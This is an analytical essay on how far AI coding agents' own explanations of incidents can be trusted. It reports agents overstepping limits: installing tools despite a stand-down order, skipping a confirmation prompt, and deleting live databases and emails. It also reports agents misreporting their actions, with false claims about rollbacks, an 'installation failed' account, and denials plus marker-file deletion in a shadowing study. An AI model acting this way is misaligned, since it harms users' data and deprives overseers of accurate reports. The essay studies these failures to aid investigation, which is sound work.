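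The first agent recommended installing a new developer tool immediately. The oversight agent objected, the head of the laboratory agreed to wait, and the first agent acknowledged an instruction to stand down. Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the tool and asked for the day's insights. The agent replied that the laboratory's systems were brittle and that the tool was the solution. The head answered "Continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent wrote that it would install the tool "with your approval" and ran the first command in the same turn.

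The installer asked for confirmation, so the agent reran it with an option that skips this step. This installed 107 components, called skills, and overwrote the registry of the agent's 17 original ones. The agent then installed a package for the whole machine and tried a command that needed administrator rights, which the system blocked. Twelve minutes after forwarding the thread, the head noticed and told the agent to stop, and it did.

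The agent gave three accounts of these events.

| Setting | The agent's account | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately afterwards, to the head | It had misread "continue" as authorisation | The word was ambiguous, but the order to stand down still applied, and the agent had not waited for a reply to its own request for approval |
| About 18 hours later, unprompted, to the oversight agent | The installation failed because a dependency was missing | The dependency was missing, but the agent had already installed 107 skills and the machine-wide package |
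| In a later debrief with the head | An appealing article had made its general duty to solve problems seem to outweigh a direct order | The agent received the order and broke it; the logs can't show how it weighed its duties |

The second account could have done the most practical harm, because anyone who believed the installation had failed would have had no reason to look for installed components. The oversight agent found and removed the machine-wide package in a routine review but missed the 107 skills and the damaged registry, which a forensic review found three days after the incident. Cuadros and Maiga attribute the gap to the routine review's narrow scope, and their published logs contain no evidence that the oversight agent relied on the message.

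The analysis is based on the logs, configuration files and messages between agents. It treats the debrief as secondary evidence, a generated narrative shaped by the head's questions and by what was in the agent's context by then. The agent's wording supports this caution. It introduced its reasoning with "My flawed logic was likely", which sounds like an inference, not a memory. It also dated the order to stand down to "earlier that day", then described the same decision as based on what was known "yesterday". It claimed that just before the article arrived it had concluded the systems were brittle, but in the published log it first says so after the article arrived.

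### Whether structured questioning helped

Cuadros and Maiga advise investigators to question agents in a structured way instead of relying on what they volunteer. This case gives that advice some support. Unprompted, the agent described the blocked administrator command as a technical problem to solve. It said that an order had been broken only when it was questioned.

But the questions may have suggested that answer. The paper's appendix includes the agent's replies but not the questions. In one reply the agent blames "a critical weighting error", and the paper calls the failure a "directive weighting error". Either the agent took the idea from the questions or the researchers took it from the agent, so the debrief isn't independent evidence for their interpretation. The laboratory also sent the agent a formal correction and a new zero-tolerance policy on installations. If these came before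 the debrief, the agent could have learned from them that its conduct was a violation.

The agent's first explanation has the same weakness. After stopping the agent, the head asked why it was installing something he had not approved. The agent's explanation was about approval, which the question had already raised.

The debrief also seems to have missed the damage, since none of the published excerpts mentions the 107 skills or the registry. The agent instead talked at length about its motives, which the laboratory couldn't verify, though it could have inspected the disk. An investigator would do better to first ask the agent to list every command it ran, each result and every file it changed, and compare the list with the logs before asking why it acted. Errors in the list would suggest that files may need checking, though a correct list wouldn't make the agent's reasons reliable.

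She could also test the questions by editing the transcript so that nobody had ordered the agent to stand down and the head had written "Yes, install it", then holding the same debrief. If the agent still confessed to overriding an order, the questions would be producing the confession.

A replay could also test the claim about "continue". An investigator could use simulated tools, replace "Continué" with "Tell me more, but don't change anything yet", and compare how often the agent starts installing. If it starts in 60 of 100 runs with the original word and 55 of 100 with the replacement, misreading the word explains little. If the count falls from 60 to two, the ambiguity mattered, although the explicit prohibition may account for some of the drop. Cuadros and Maiga ran no replays, and they say that isolating the effect of the forwarded thread would take a controlled experiment.

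### The Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of the software investor Jason Lemkin, who was using it to build an application. This happened during a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing. According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent then told him that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of his database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

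The agent had made a false claim about the product and another about its own actions. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation already said a rollback reverts database changes. Anyone could therefore have checked the claim about the product within minutes. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he might have given up on data he could recover.

Tom's Hardware wrote that the agent had "lied", in quotation marks. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin thought the agent might have fabricated the answer or might have lacked information about the recovery options. The published screenshots don't show which happened.

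### Two deletions in 2026

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent had been working in staging, a separate test environment, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the agent's explanation in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

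When asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it had not checked, and that it had broken every principle it was given. Crane called this "the agent on the record, in writing". But the agent had its rules in its context and could see from the conversation that it had deleted something without being asked, so another model given the same transcript could have written much of the same confession. The claim that it guessed is different, because it implies that the agent did not realise the database was live. A reviewer could test this claim by rerunning the session with a tool output stating that the volume belonged to the live system. If the deletions stopped, the claim would be more credible, though the added line might also have stopped them by acting as a warning.

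Crane was too pessimistic when he wrote that the backups had gone with the volume and that the most recent recoverable one was three months old. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that the company recovered the database. The agent's description of the deletion as irreversible was still more accurate than the recovery suggests, because before the incident customers could not recover data themselves after a deletion made through this interface, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

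Two months earlier, Claude Code had deleted the database of an online course platform while working for Alexey Grigorev. His post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, includes a reason the agent gave before acting. Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems according to a state file listing what exists. He had changed computers without copying the state file, so Terraform created duplicates of systems he already had. Claude was deleting these one by one when it said it would use Terraform's destroy command instead, because Terraform had created them and this would be cleaner. Grigorev found this logical and let it continue.

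The user hadn't noticed that Claude had unpacked an archive from his old computer and replaced the current state file with an older one, which listed the live platform. Claude's stated reason made sense for the duplicates, but it left out the file replacement, which was why the command reached the live platform. Nothing in Claude's explanation shows whether it had registered what the replacement file contained. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake explains only why the duplicates existed. Amazon's support staff restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion.

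| Case | Claim about the world | Claim about actions | Claim about motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Rollback doesn't cover databases: false | It destroyed every version: false | It panicked: unverified |
| PocketOS | Deleting a volume is irreversible: true for the customer at the time, but the host recovered the data | It didn't read Railway's documentation first: checkable in the session log, which Crane's post does not include | It guessed that only staging would be affected: unverified, but a replay could test it |
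| Grigorev | Terraform had created the resources: true of the duplicates, but the state file now listed the live platform | It would run the destroy command: true | It chose the cleaner method: plausible, but incomplete |

### "I panicked"

Replit's agent also told Lemkin that it had panicked. SFist (2025) stated this as fact in its headline, and Tom's Hardware wrote that the agent "admitted" it "when pushed". Lemkin had pushed hard, berating the agent and having it write a grovelling apology to Replit's support staff (Goedecke, *Do not yell at the language model*).

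People who have destroyed something in a hurry often say they panicked, and a model has learned from a great deal of their writing. An agent that had misread an instruction might also tell an angry user that it panicked, in which case a reviewer couldn't tell from the answer which had happened. Nobody has reported measuring any internal state of Replit's agent. Agitation may not even make models more destructive, since Anthropic found that steering Claude Mythos Preview towards frustration or paranoia made destructive actions rarer.

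Reporters have practical reasons to rely on such statements, since users can post screenshots of them within hours while the full logs stay private. A human confession is persuasive because the person can lose a job or a court case over it, but an agent has no comparable reason to hold back. A headline that uses "confesses" or "admits" implies that the agent's statement is true.

Coverage of PocketOS shows how news reports can add errors when they retell an agent's explanation. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) said the agent "did not hallucinate" in explaining itself. It also reported that the agent had misread a command to clean up unused resources, although in the confession it printed, the agent said nobody had asked for a deletion. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* used the word "exclaim" for a line against guessing that the agent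 was apparently quoting from its rules. By contrast, The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warned that some details came from the chatbot and should be treated with caution.

Corrections may not reach the records that researchers use. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which has an AI-generated summary, lists "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his data. A reviewer who counted such entries would overestimate how often deletions are permanent.

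Companies and users also state causes with more confidence than their evidence allows. Abdelwahab writes that the PocketOS agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", but Railway's servers could record only the request, not the reason for it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an agent built with OpenClaw had begun deleting her email despite an instruction to wait for approval. She said that context compaction had dropped the instruction (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her explanation is plausible because Wang and colleagues produced the same failure experimentally, but CoClaw notes that nobody has independently confirmed it.

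The agent later acknowledged that it had violated Yue's instructions and apologised, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. If Yue is right that compaction had removed the relevant instruction from the agent's context, the agent could not have knowingly disregarded it, and may have learned of the violation from her complaint. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop. The software may not have passed her messages to the model in time, or the model may have received and ignored them. Reviewers could tell which happened from the log of what reached the model.

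### How far one case can go

A single case can establish that a failure is possible and which safeguards did not prevent it. In the PocketOS case, the access key gave the agent control over the company's whole Railway account, a problem that needed fixing whatever the agent's motive. A case can also disprove a generalisation. Abdelwahab writes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, but in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 reportedly wiped a developer's live database, stopped to check the damage, and told him unprompted that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) takes this account from the developer's Reddit post, so it is only as reliable as that post. Another developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files is even harder to check, because the original post had disappeared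 by the time TechRadar published *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.

Cases like these can't show how often agents misreport what they did. People post about dramatic failures, and an agent that makes a small mistake and describes it accurately rarely becomes news. Even a well-documented case gives little idea of the risk. The Cincinnati agent had run for about two weeks without a comparable incident, but if each day carried the same independent risk, *p*, the chance of 14 clean days would be

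(1 − p)¹⁴

The chance of two clean weeks stays above 5% until the daily risk reaches about 19%, so that result would not have been surprising even for a very unsafe agent.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) measured how often agents disclosed a security problem, which can't be calculated from news stories because they don't give the total number of cases. The experiment used module shadowing, in which a planted file runs in place of legitimate software because it has the same name. In 62 trials where the planted code ran, only 13 of the agents' final reports (21%) mentioned the security problem. Three of those 13 denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. With so few reports, the true share of false denials among reports that mention the problem could be anywhere from about 5% to 54%.

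Checking the files afterwards did not always reveal an omission. The planted code left a marker file when it ran, but in one trial an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna deleted the marker, and in another it overwrote the marker with a summary of its task. A user who looked only at the final folder could have concluded that nothing had happened, but the independent file-system log recorded that the code ran.
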